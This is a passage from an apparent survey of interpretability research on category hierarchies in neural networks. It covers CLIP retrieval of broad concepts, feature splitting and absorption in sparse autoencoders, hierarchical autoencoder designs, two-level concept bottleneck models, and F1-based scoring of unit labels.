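Diera and Scherp then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few learned features, to change small parts of that activity. Adding the features for hypernyms easily made the probe report that relation, but removing them did little to suppress it. For hyponyms, adding and removing features both worked. This suggests that the model stores the hypernym relation in more places than the hyponym relation. However, they measured the effects on the probe, not on what the model wrote, so the result doesn't show that the model would get better or worse at naming an animal's family.

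In vision models, information about broad categories may become readable only near the end of processing. Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, showed several models images of printed words and trained probes on each layer. In CLIP, the probes could identify letters in early layers and parts of speech in the middle. They could identify meaning well, including whether a word named an animal, a tool or a piece of furniture, only about nine tenths of the way through. Similar-sized models trained without language developed hardly any of this information. Karki and colleagues used one set of ten categories, with no narrower ones for comparison, so the late rise in information about word meaning may not be specific to broad categories.

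### Searching for broad words

CLIP can also search a collection of pictures by comparing each one with a written query. Rodriguez, Tavassoli and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Performance of Text-to-Image Retrieval Models Generalize…?*, found that such models do up to four times better with descriptive queries, such as "people chopping vegetables", than with conceptual ones, such as "family vacations". Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues (2026), in *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures*, reported that the best predictor of failure in their study was a concept's position in WordNet, and that concepts near the top were the hardest to find.

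A search for "furniture" could fail because pictures of furniture don't look alike, or because CLIP places the word far from the pictures. Sebastian and colleagues measured these two possible causes separately in three archives of historical photographs, labeled with terms from a thesaurus of art and architecture. Photographs with narrower labels resembled one another somewhat more (the correlation with depth in the thesaurus was 0.25). This agrees with Rosch and colleagues' finding that outlines of furniture in general overlapped much less than outlines of chairs. But depth had almost no correlation with how well the searches worked (0.003), so the WordNet finding doesn't hold for every collection and vocabulary.

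This is partly because the two causes of failure were nearly unrelated. In two of the archives, the worst results came from labels whose photographs looked alike but lay far from the word in CLIP's representation. A search for such a label misses all its photographs, whereas if the photographs are scattered, a few may lie near the word. Extra training on the archives more than doubled the average search score, mainly by bringing words and photographs closer together, and the broader labels moved closest.

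Among CLIP-style models, better image classification doesn't seem to bring a more human arrangement of categories. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026) extracted hierarchies from the models' representations and compared them with three hierarchies made by people. The hierarchies from the more accurate models matched all three less closely.

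Sebastian and colleagues also checked whether the effect of depth followed a curve, with labels in the middle of the thesaurus doing better or worse than those above and below. They found little sign of this in any archive. This test is the closest these search experiments come to testing for a basic level, but a fixed depth in a thesaurus is no more reliable a guide to the basic level than a fixed depth in WordNet.

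## How sparse autoencoders divide a hierarchy of categories

To use a probe, a researcher must choose a category in advance, such as "animal", "dog" or "poodle". A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of items, called latents, and rewrites a network's activity as a sum of a few of them. The level of the categories these latents stand for depends partly on how many latents the dictionary has and how few it may use at a time. Finding many latents for categories like "dog" would therefore not by itself show that the network represents concepts mainly at the basic level.

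### Reconstruction and sparsity

Let x be the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one word or picture. The autoencoder gives each latent an activation f, which is zero or positive, and a direction v, which is a vector of length 1. Its reconstruction of x is

x̂ = b + Σ f × v

where the sum runs over all the latents and b is a constant offset. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule that computes the activations, to minimise the average of

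|x − x̂|² + λ × Σ f

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when latents are active, and λ sets its strength. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening them and shrinking the activations. Some versions replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents.

Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The smallest had 768 latents and the largest had 98,304, but the average number active at once rose only from 35 to 44. The reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. A larger dictionary therefore describes each word with about as many latents as a small one, but it contains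 more specialised latents.

The fictitious tools from the tests of category utility show how this makes size a granularity setting. Each of the eight kinds of tool has 5 of the 22 attributes, so a list of 22 ones and zeros can represent it. Suppose that the autoencoder has no offset and may use only one latent per tool. The smallest possible error then comes from these dictionaries:

| Number of latents | What the latents stand for | Error per tool |
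|---|---|---|
| 2 | pounders, cutters | 2.25 |
| 4 | hammers, bricks, knives, pizza cutters | 0.50 |
| 8 | each kind of tool separately | 0 |

The tools are the same in every row, but the size of the dictionary determines whether the latents are superordinate, basic or subordinate. The error is a better guide to the structure of the data, because it falls by 1.75 between two and four latents but by only 0.5 between four and eight. GPT-2 has no such step, and its error falls a little less with each doubling of the dictionary, from 2.72 to 2.22, 1.89, 1.63 and so on. Individual subjects may still have a preferred level, since a dictionary for GPT-2 covers thousands of subjects at once and steps at different sizes could blur into a smooth curve.

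### Splitting and the search for canonical units

Researchers call it feature splitting when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues recount an early example from Bricken and colleagues, who found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger dictionary had three base64 latents instead, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

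Splitting can be harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise, and a classifier using both identifies words starting with the letter clearly better than one using either alone.

Leask and colleagues moved latents from one dictionary to another to find out how much of a larger dictionary consists of finer versions of old latents. They first compared the latents' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller dictionary usually reduced its error, so they carried information that it lacked. Adding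 the other 879 mostly increased the error, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice. They were useful only as replacements for its coarser latents.

Some latents in larger dictionaries resembled several smaller-dictionary latents at once. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents to see whether it could break them into parts. It expressed the latent for Albert Einstein as a sum of latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". In a test on 1,000 latents, a language model given only descriptions of the parts identified the original latent from five options 73% of the time. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

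Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size provides a network's canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of concepts that can't be divided further. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain them. Leask and colleagues instead advise choosing the size that suits the task. They studied only two language models and none of the very largest dictionaries, but a mathematical argument supports the same conclusion.

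### Why the "dog" latent goes silent on poodles

Suppose a network represents "dog" by a direction d and what distinguishes poodles from other dogs by a direction p. Both have length 1, and they are perpendicular, as in the geometry Park and colleagues described. An ordinary dog gives x = d and a poodle gives x = d + p, so p never occurs without d. A dictionary with two latents can reconstruct both values of x perfectly in two ways.

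- **Faithful latents.** One latent has the direction d and the other has p. On a poodle, both have an activation of 1, so the summed activation is 2.
- **A merged latent.** The "poodle" latent has the direction (d + p)/√2, which also has length 1. An activation of √2 reproduces d + p exactly, so the summed activation is only √2, or about 1.41. The "dog" latent has to be silent, or the reconstruction would contain d twice.

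An ordinary dog produces a total activation of 1 either way. Merging therefore reduces the loss by 0.59λ on every poodle without increasing it on other dogs, and the "dog" latent comes to activate only for dogs that aren't poodles. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the narrower latent has absorbed part of the broader one. Limiting the number of active latents has the same effect, since the merged solution uses one latent for a poodle and the faithful one uses two.

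The autoencoder can produce this behaviour with simple rules. If the "dog" latent's activation is the dot product of x with d − p, it is 1 for an ordinary dog and 0 for a poodle. Training can also reach this behaviour gradually, because even a partial change lowers the summed activation. If the "poodle" latent takes over half of d, the sum on a poodle falls to 0.5 + √1.25, or about 1.62.

This calculation follows *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which keeps all directions at length 1. Chanin and colleagues had already proved the same tendency using a longer merged direction, which lowers the sparsity penalty from 2 to 1. They also simulated a less strict hierarchy, in which the narrow concept occurred without the broad one 5% of the time. In that simulation, the broad latent stayed active when both concepts were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

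### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption using the first letters of words, which are easy to check. Every "short" is a word starting with S, just as every poodle is a dog. In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for the language model Gemma 2, one latent seemed to detect words starting with S. It activated on the other S-words in a test prompt but not on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead.

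The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's was, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed about as much of that direction. Deleting the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from it, deleting the rest made no significant difference. The model was still using the fact that "short" starts with S, but the dictionary represented that fact in the "short" latent instead of the main one.

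They then measured how often this happens. Their absorption rate is the share of words that a probe classifies correctly but for which the main latents do not activate and another latent clearly provides the information about the letter. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. The effect of size makes sense because a larger dictionary has room for more narrow latents, each of which can absorb part of a broader one. The true rates are probably higher, since this measure ignores cases in which the main latent is only weakened or several latents together replace it.

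Relaxing the sparsity does not simply solve the problem. When few latents were active at once, the first-letter latents were rarely wrong but missed many words, and when many were active, they missed few words but were often wrong. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews further evidence that the sparsity setting changes what the latents mean. Latents tend to mix concepts that occur together when too few are active, and to mix concepts in other ways when too many are active.

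*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a case closer to ordinary categories, in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one responded to "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which now had its own latent. The derivation applies to any nested pair that a network represents as a sum, though neither experiment measured absorption between "dog" and "poodle".

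### Splitting has no natural stopping point

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) generalises the argument to whole dictionaries, proving that an optimal dictionary can't contain a latent that is active only when another latent is active. "Labrador" and "dog" therefore can't both be faithful latents unless their directions are identical. Splitting avoids the problem by replacing "dog" with the breeds, which never occur together. Absorption also replaces "dog" with narrower categories that never occur together, but one of them is "any other dog".

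In principle, a growing dictionary keeps splitting categories past breeds such as "poodle", down to particular mentions of poodles. Whenever two latents with different directions are active on the same input, a single latent pointing at that input could replace them with less total activation. If the dictionary is large enough, an optimal solution can therefore have a separate latent for every input. It needs fewer latents than inputs only when several inputs lie in the same direction from the offset, or so close to the offset that representing them isn't worth the penalty.

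Dorrell tested the theory on an autoencoder for GPT-2. Among about 3,700 latents that were active often enough to check, he found no pair that broke the rule on the kind of text used for training. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. Apparent hierarchies between latents can therefore arise just from applying an autoencoder to unfamiliar text. The theory also describes ideal solutions to the objective, which real autoencoders may not reach because they compute their activations in simpler ways.

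Finding many latents for basic-level categories such as "dog" does not show that the basic level has a special status in the network. The latents may have stopped splitting at that level because of the dictionary's size and sparsity. A missing "dog" latent also does not show that the network lacks the category, because every breed's latent can contain the "dog" direction.

Even latents that are easy to describe may reveal little about the network. Shi and colleagues discuss controls in which researchers kept parts of an autoencoder random, or close to their random starting values, and trained the rest. On a test of how well a verbal description predicts when a latent is active, these controls scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. When a classifier had to recognise a concept from a single latent, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. Full training made more difference in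 other tests, such as one that used latents to control a particular computation in the model. A count of basic-level latents would still need a control of this kind.

### Ways to keep the broad latents

Several newer autoencoders change the objective or the structure so that the "dog" latent can stay active on poodles. The Matryoshka autoencoder of Bussmann and colleagues trains dictionaries of several sizes at once, each containing the smaller ones. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the input by itself, and the objective adds up their reconstruction errors.

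In the poodle example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains "dog" but not "poodle". If "dog" is active on a poodle, the smallest dictionary misses only p, and its error is 1. If "dog" is inactive, the error is |d + p|², which is 2. Leaving "dog" inactive still lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ, but it now adds 1 to the error, so absorption no longer lowers the total loss unless λ is large.

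In a simulated hierarchy, the Matryoshka autoencoder recovered both the broad and narrow concepts, while a standard one showed absorption. On Gemma 2, it showed much less absorption than standard autoencoders and isolated particular concepts better, though its reconstructions were slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the method does not remove the problems entirely, and that two training runs may not produce the same useful latents.

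The hierarchical autoencoder of Muchane and colleagues builds the taxonomy into its architecture. Each top-level latent has its own small autoencoder with 16 or 64 sublatents, which runs only when the top-level latent is active. A "poodle" sublatent under "dog" could therefore be active only when "dog" is. At most one sublatent per top-level latent can contribute, which suits breeds, since a dog usually has only one. Training also gives some weight to how well the top level reconstructs the input on its own, so that its latents have to be meaningful without their sublatents.

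On Gemma 2, this design gave better reconstructions and less absorption than a standard autoencoder with the same number of top-level latents. It also had fewer duplicate latents for different languages. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight most active latents at the end of each version. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 of the 16 latents appeared on only one of the two lists, compared with 9.8 for the standard autoencoder.

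In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) allow more levels and learn during training which latent belongs under which. They show that a broad latent can be active whenever a narrow one is, even when the narrow concept doesn't belong under the broad one. For example, a latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", was weakly active whenever a latent for words like "Republican" and "Democrat" was. They therefore also require the directions of both latents to resemble the narrow concept's own direction, which they estimate with a probe.

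In the Tree autoencoder, a latent can be active only if its parent is, and each layer has to improve on the reconstruction from the layers above it. During training, unused latents are periodically moved to parents that need more children. On GPT-2, the method found many more parent-child pairs that met both requirements than Matryoshka autoencoders did, with about as little absorption and better reconstructions. But because the structure is rigid, many latents were never active, and some pairs still failed the test of meaning.

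Jin and colleagues keep the ordinary dictionary and add a penalty for inconsistency between inputs. For each latent, it squares the activations across a batch of inputs, adds them up and takes the square root. Consider a batch of 90 ordinary dogs and 10 poodles:

| Latents | Ordinary sparsity penalty | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful "dog" and "poodle" | 100 + 10 = 110 | √100 + √10 = 13.2 |
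| "Dog" silent on poodles | 90 + 10√2 = 104.1 | √90 + √20 = 14.0 |

The ordinary penalty favours absorption, and the new one favours the faithful latents. In this example, the preference reverses if poodles outnumber the other dogs. The method compares each latent only with the one whose direction is most similar and weights the penalty by that similarity, so perpendicular latents are not penalised. Jin and colleagues derive a more general condition under which the penalty discourages absorption. The condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 cases of absorption they checked.

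Jin and colleagues compared the methods on Gemma 2, using 65,536 latents for each. Their penalty reduced splitting and absorption without making the reconstructions worse. Matryoshka autoencoders reduced both further, but were the only method with noticeably worse reconstructions. Jin and colleagues warn that their penalty may also suppress real distinctions between concepts with similar directions, which could matter for closely related categories.

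### Whether the remedies find human levels

These methods preserve broad latents alongside narrow ones, but they don't determine which level "dog" belongs to. Researchers choose the number of levels. The hierarchical autoencoder has two, the Tree autoencoders in the main experiments had two or four, and Jin and colleagues gave their Matryoshka autoencoders five nested sizes. The training objective doesn't tie any of these levels to the basic level. The first latents in a Matryoshka dictionary are the ones that most reduce the error across the training data, so if that data were text about dog breeding, "poodle" might come before "mammal".

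The resulting hierarchies also differ from a taxonomy because they group concepts that tend to appear in the same contexts, which only partly matches how people nest categories. Muchane and colleagues found a "marriage" latent with sublatents for divorce and engagement, although divorce is not a kind of marriage. Their latent for the San Francisco Bay Area has a sublatent for Stanford, which is a place within the area. Their "airport" latent has one sublatent for American airports and another for the word "airport" itself.

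*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect such mismatches. The paper treats a concept as a set of inputs and examines whether it matches the set on which a latent, or a combination of latents, is active. One latent's set can lie inside another's without matching any human category. The paper also shows that adding latents to a standard autoencoder doesn't always help, because the autoencoder can draw only flat boundaries. If some non-poodles lie between the poodles in the network's representation, no combination of active latents can pick out exactly the poodles.

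The tests described here measure whether broad latents stay active and whether parent and child latents are related, but not whether a latent is superordinate, basic or subordinate. To test that, researchers could label the same inputs "animal", "dog" and "poodle" and measure how completely and how exclusively each latent covers each category, then repeat the test with many dictionary sizes and with random directions as controls. If latents for "dog" appeared across a wider range of sizes than latents for "animal" or "poodle", and only in the trained dictionaries, that would be some evidence of a preferred level. The training text would also have to mention the three levels equally often, because frequency alone can give a category its own latent.

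## Concept bottleneck models that explain at two or more levels

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find concepts in a network that has already been trained. In a concept bottleneck model, they choose the concepts before training, and the model has to base its predictions on them. They can therefore choose how granular the concepts are, and several recent models use broad and narrow concepts together.

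### One flat list

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the approach on photographs of 200 bird species. The first part of their model, g, turns a photograph x into 112 scores for concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The second part, f, predicts the species from those scores alone, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). For birds, f is a single linear layer, which multiplies each score by a weight for each species and adds the results. A person can see, for example, that "black wings" contributed most to the answer "crow".

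A person can also correct the model. If glare has made black wings look white, the person changes that score and f recalculates the species. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections improved accuracy substantially. Without corrections, their best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Corrections are reliable only if the scores mean what their names suggest. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes leakage, in which the scores carry extra information about the picture. The second part of the model then relies on this information instead of the named concepts, which undermines both the explanation and the corrections.

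A flat list of concepts tends to produce explanations at one level because f has only one set of labels to predict. Every picture in the collection shows a bird, so a score for "bird" can't help f choose between species. The useful concepts are those that differ between species, such as crows and ravens.

Researchers can put broad and narrow concepts in the same list, but the model then treats them as unrelated. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that switching off "animal" in such a model leaves "dog" switched on. They also measured how often a broad concept such as "building" was active when a narrower one such as "school" was. For a flat model of scene photographs, the figure fell from 63% to 8% as they allowed fewer concepts to be active. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces the flat list with a tree of smaller lists, so each prediction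 relies mainly on the concepts along one path.

### HIL-CBM's two lists

Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, cite Rosch and colleagues to justify adding a second level. They consider it more natural to say that something is a bird with a soft grey back, and so probably a chickadee, than to mention only the back. Their model, HIL-CBM, predicts both a broader and a narrower label, each from its own list of concepts.

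The language model GPT-4 supplies the concepts, so nobody has to annotate pictures. It lists the features most important for recognising each category and the things most often seen around it. Xie and colleagues then remove long phrases, near-copies of the category names and concepts that rarely fit the pictures. For ImageNet, the upper list has 366 concepts for 61 categories. They took the lower lists from an earlier single-level model, the label-free concept bottleneck model, to keep the comparison fair.

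A pretrained network processes the picture and passes the result to two concept layers. Training adjusts each unit in these layers to respond to the pictures that CLIP matches with that unit's concept. An additional loss penalises differences between the image regions that most affect each layer. In a picture of a dog on a lawn, if the upper layer uses the dog to detect "four legs", the lower layer should also use the dog, not the lawn, to detect "black and white fur".

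Two classifiers then predict the labels, for example "dog" from the upper concepts and "Tibetan mastiff" from the lower ones. They first train separately and then together, with a loss intended to prevent pairs such as "cat" and "golden retriever". This loss pools the scores s of all the labels at both levels:

loss = 2 ln(Σ e^s) − s(correct parent) − s(correct child)

The formula penalises wrong answers, but not mismatches between the two levels. If the model labels a golden retriever "cat" and "tabby", the loss is the same as for "cat" and "beagle" with equal scores. The formula can therefore improve agreement only by bringing both answers closer to the correct labels.

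### Accuracy and the effect of the second level

The models in the table all use the same kind of pretrained network, and their final classifiers rely on only a few inputs per label.

| Model | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Scenes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow labels: ordinary classifier | 58.3% | 76.0% | 38.5% | 74.4% |
| Narrow labels: single-level label-free model | 65.1% | 74.3% | 43.7% | 72.0% |
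| Narrow labels: HIL-CBM without the two extra losses | 68.8% | 73.9% | 45.4% | 72.0% |
| Narrow labels: HIL-CBM | 69.5% | 75.4% | 47.6% | 75.5% |
| Broad labels: ordinary network with two classifiers | 72.4% | 83.8% | 62.7% | 82.5% |
| Broad labels: HIL-CBM | 73.6% | 83.1% | 57.9% | 81.5% |

HIL-CBM predicted narrow labels more accurately than the earlier concept bottleneck models of this kind, though on ImageNet it beat the best of them by only 0.2 percentage points. When the final classifiers could use every concept, it did slightly worse than an ordinary classifier on all four datasets.

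Adding a second level doesn't by itself seem to help with narrow labels. Without the two extra losses, HIL-CBM did about as well as the single-level model on birds and ImageNet. On ImageNet, adding only the loss on labels raised accuracy from 72.0% to 74.9%, while adding only the loss on image regions raised it to 72.7%. But the versions without the loss on labels also skipped the joint training stage, so some of the 2.9-point gain may come from longer training. Longer training explained about half of the gain in Wang and Cottrell's experiment with basic labels. The number of concepts explains very little, because giving the single-level model as many concepts as HIL-CBM's two lists combined improved it by at most 0.14 points.

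The two classifiers gave matching answers for 89.6% of the birds and 84.4% of the ImageNet pictures. For about one ImageNet picture in six, the model therefore explains a parent and a child category that don't belong together. On ImageNet, looking up the parent of the lower, "expert" classifier's answer gave the correct parent category 87.8% of the time. The upper classifier, whose level Xie and colleagues describe as a novice's first impression, was right 81.5% of the time.

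### What 50 raters thought of the explanations

Xie and colleagues recruited 50 people online to rate explanations of 35 random ImageNet pictures. Participants rated how much the explanation helped them understand why the model had chosen the correct class, and how much they agreed that the explanation was accurate, both on a scale from 1 ("none at all") to 5 ("a great deal").

| Ratings | Single-level model | HIL-CBM |
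|---|---|---|
| Helps understanding: average | 2.85 | 3.39 |
| Helps understanding: "a lot" or "a great deal" | 34% | 51% |
| Accurate: average | 2.84 | 3.38 |
| Accurate: "a lot" or "a great deal" | 33% | 49% |

People clearly preferred HIL-CBM's explanations, but these also contained more information, with two labels and a set of concepts for each. The study had no version with two sets of concepts at the same level to control for this. The raters also couldn't see how either model worked, so when they rated accuracy, they could only judge whether the concepts seemed to fit the picture and the label. Asking people to predict the model's answers from its explanations would have tested their understanding more directly.

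### Whether the upper level is the basic level

Xie and colleagues call the upper level basic, but they define it as the direct parent of each label, not by measuring which names people use. CIFAR-100 comes with these parent categories. For the other datasets, they told GPT-4 to group the labels into "one level of higher categories".

The upper level is basic for some pictures, superordinate for others and below basic for the bird species. For dog breeds it is "dog", which is a basic category. ImageNet labels such as "banana" and "hammer" are already basic, so their parents must be broader. In CIFAR-100, the parent of "chair" is "household furniture", and Rosch's students could not agree on a single attribute of furniture. The 200 bird species form 70 groups, averaging fewer than three species each, so these groups are much narrower than "bird".

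Xie and colleagues leave out "animal" because its typical features, such as being alive or breathing, are vague or hard to see. They leave out "canine" partly because such names may be too unfamiliar to help. People list few attributes for superordinate categories, which fits the first reason. However, Malashin and colleagues found that image classifiers separate animals from artifacts early in training, so the visible differences may be hard to describe rather than hard to detect. HIL-CBM's experiments don't compare "dog" with "animal" or "canine".

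To show that the basic level itself helps, researchers would need to train at least three versions of the model on the same pictures and narrow labels. For a Yorkshire terrier, the upper label would be "animal" in one version, "dog" in another and "terrier" in the third. The basic names would come from what people call the pictures, and all the explanations would contain the same number of concepts. A fourth version with random groups would show the effect of merely having a second level. If people predicted the model's answers better with "dog" than with either "animal" or "terrier", that would be a basic-level advantage.

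### Whole pictures and patches

*Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2024) uses two levels that differ in how much of the picture the model examines. The high level compares the whole picture with class names, such as "Arctic fox". The low level cuts the picture into 16 patches and compares each with descriptions of parts, textures or background. Both levels predict the same narrow classes. Their order of generality is nearly the reverse of HIL-CBM's, since a high-level name such as "Arctic fox" applies to one species and a low-level description such as "white fur" applies to many.

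The model learns which concepts to switch on for each picture, and it can use a low-level concept only if that concept belongs to a class name that is switched on. This link raised the low level's accuracy from 59.6% to 73.2% on birds and from 58.2% to 78.5% on ImageNet. Some of the improvement may come from the high level passing on the answer, because its concepts are the names of the classes the model has to predict.

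The explanations are less impressive than the accuracy. Panousis and colleagues compared the low-level concepts the model turned on for each bird with the attributes people had marked. They divided the number on both lists by the number on either list and got an average of 17.6%, compared with 10.4% without the link. If both lists had 30 entries, 17.6% would mean they shared only nine. A simpler measure gave 81%, but it also counts the many attributes on neither list as agreement.

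When the model classifies a picture, information passes only from the high level to the low level. Switching off a wrong class name therefore also removes any low-level concepts that belong only to it. Correcting a low-level concept can't change the high-level prediction.

### Splitting a broad concept

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, use concept splitting to discover narrower concepts automatically from broad concept labels. They use a variant of the bottleneck model that represents each concept by 16 numbers instead of one score. Even if the training labels record only whether a picture contains vegetables, the 16 numbers may differ between onions and carrots. This extra information would be a form of leakage in an ordinary bottleneck model, but concept splitting turns it into concepts that people can inspect.

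The method collects these numbers from every picture in which the model detects vegetables and trains a sparse autoencoder on them. Each latent provides a new yes-or-no label, which might correspond to "onion". A second autoencoder does the same for pictures without vegetables. Hill and colleagues then train a new two-level model on the original and discovered labels.

They tested the method on five collections with some narrower labels held back. They measured the probability that a picture with the concept scores higher than one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. The averages ranged from 0.85 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 to 0.88 for a two-level model trained without the discovered labels. These averages include only latents that matched a held-back label with a score above 0.7, so they don't show how many of the other latents make sense. Accuracy on the main task stayed within two percentage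 points of the original model's.

For ImageNet, they started with 55 broad concepts, such as "plant", "tool" and "vehicle", and used CLIP to name the discovered ones. Twenty participants, mostly students, colleagues, friends and family, judged the results:

- Asked whether the narrower concept was an example of the broad one, they said yes 60.6% of the time and no 27.4% of the time. In another 7.3% of cases they said the two were the same, which means that the split had produced nothing narrower. For random words, they said yes 3.8% of the time.
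- Asked whether a picture showed the concept the method had assigned to it, they said yes 54.8% of the time, compared with 0.9% for random pictures.

The method performed far better than chance, but more than a third of the pictures did not show the named concept. Either the label or the automatically chosen name could be wrong.

*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) adds another level to the method with a hierarchical autoencoder inspired by that of Muchane and colleagues. Starting from "contains fruit", the method can find "apple" and then "red apple". On computer-generated kitchen scenes, the average scores were 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for their varieties. The model identified the recipe 58% of the time, about as often as the two-level model (57%), compared with 63% for an uninterpretable network. Neither version of the method is designed to find the basic level,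 because the original labels determine where the splitting starts and the autoencoder's settings affect how far it goes.

### Correcting a concept at one level

A correction at one level should also change whatever follows from it at the other levels, but in HIL-CBM this doesn't happen automatically, because the narrow classifier uses only the lower list. Correcting "four legs" in the upper list can change "cat" to "dog" but doesn't change the predicted breed. The user has to correct the broad label and then restrict the narrow classifier to breeds of dog. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with examples but don't measure how often it works.

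When a person marks "onion" as present, explicit rules in Hill and colleagues' two-level model switch on "vegetables" and set every other kind of vegetable to zero. The first rule is always right, but the second is wrong for a kitchen that also has carrots. Even so, correcting discovered concepts generally improved accuracy, and on birds and kitchens it helped more than in a model that listed the same concepts without a hierarchy. Some corrections had no effect on accuracy or slightly reduced it.

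The problem was worse with three levels. Correcting some of the discovered concepts lowered accuracy, especially in the kitchen scenes, although correcting the original broad concepts still worked well. Hill and colleagues suspect that errors or biases in the discovered labels are the cause. If the latent matched with "apple" also responds to some pears, the final classifier learns what that mixture predicts. A person who then sets the concept to the correct value for apples may cause a wrong prediction.

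Uyterlinde and colleagues' model represents each concept as a region in a curved space, with the regions of narrower concepts inside those of broader ones. Switching off "animal" therefore also switches off "dog". Corrections fixed 19% more of the wrong predictions than in a flat model. Adding parent-child links from WordNet to the flat model didn't help, because most of the model's concepts weren't in WordNet. Uyterlinde and colleagues also note that bird species differ mainly in local details, such as a spotted wing, which don't form a hierarchy.

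In *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning*, Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) calculate the levels from the attributes that classes share. For example, dogs, cats and tigers are all vertebrates, but only cats and tigers are feline. Their model learns the more general attributes in earlier layers. When the model misclassified an input, correcting attributes at the level where it had first ruled out the right class worked better than correcting them only at the last layer.

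Vemuri and colleagues also tried a hierarchy written by GPT-4, which was almost as accurate on 100 ImageNet classes as the calculated one (91.5%, compared with 91.9%). But when they switched off a random 1% of the attributes, accuracy fell to 60.6% with the calculated hierarchy and only to 89.2% with GPT-4's. They interpret the small drop as leakage, since the predictions hardly seem to depend on the named attributes. It could also mean that GPT-4's hierarchy repeats the same information under several names. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point with either hierarchy.

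## Choosing how general a concept label should be

The level of label that readers grasp most easily may differ from the level that fits what the network computes. For example, if part of a network responds to anything with fur, the label "dog" is easy to understand but wrong. It therefore makes sense to find out which labels fit before asking which of them readers would prefer.

### Scoring labels for one unit

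A unit is any single value inside a network, such as a neuron or a latent in a sparse autoencoder. It fires on a picture when its value exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose a unit fires on 200 of 1,000 pictures: 45 of the 50 poodles, 135 of the 150 other dogs, 15 of the 300 other animals and 5 of the 500 pictures without animals.

A label's precision is the share of those 200 pictures that it fits. Its recall is how often the unit fires on pictures that the label fits. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

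| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision × recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Animal | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Anything | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Precision alone always favours the broader label, since every dog is an animal, and the empty label "anything" has a precision of 1. Cue validity has the same flaw when the cue is the unit's firing instead of an attribute such as wings. Precision times recall is Jones's collocation. It agrees with F1 here, but F1 penalises a label more when its precision and recall are unequal. For example, a label with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.3 has a higher product than a label with 0.5 for both (0.30 against 0.25), but a lower F1 (0.46 against 0.50).

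A broader label improves F1 when the unit fires on a share of the added pictures larger than half the current F1. Going from "poodle" to "dog" adds 150 pictures of other dogs, and the unit fires on 90% of them, far above the 18% needed, so F1 rises. Going from "dog" to "animal" adds 300 pictures of other animals, but the unit fires on only 5% of them, far below the 45% needed, so F1 falls.

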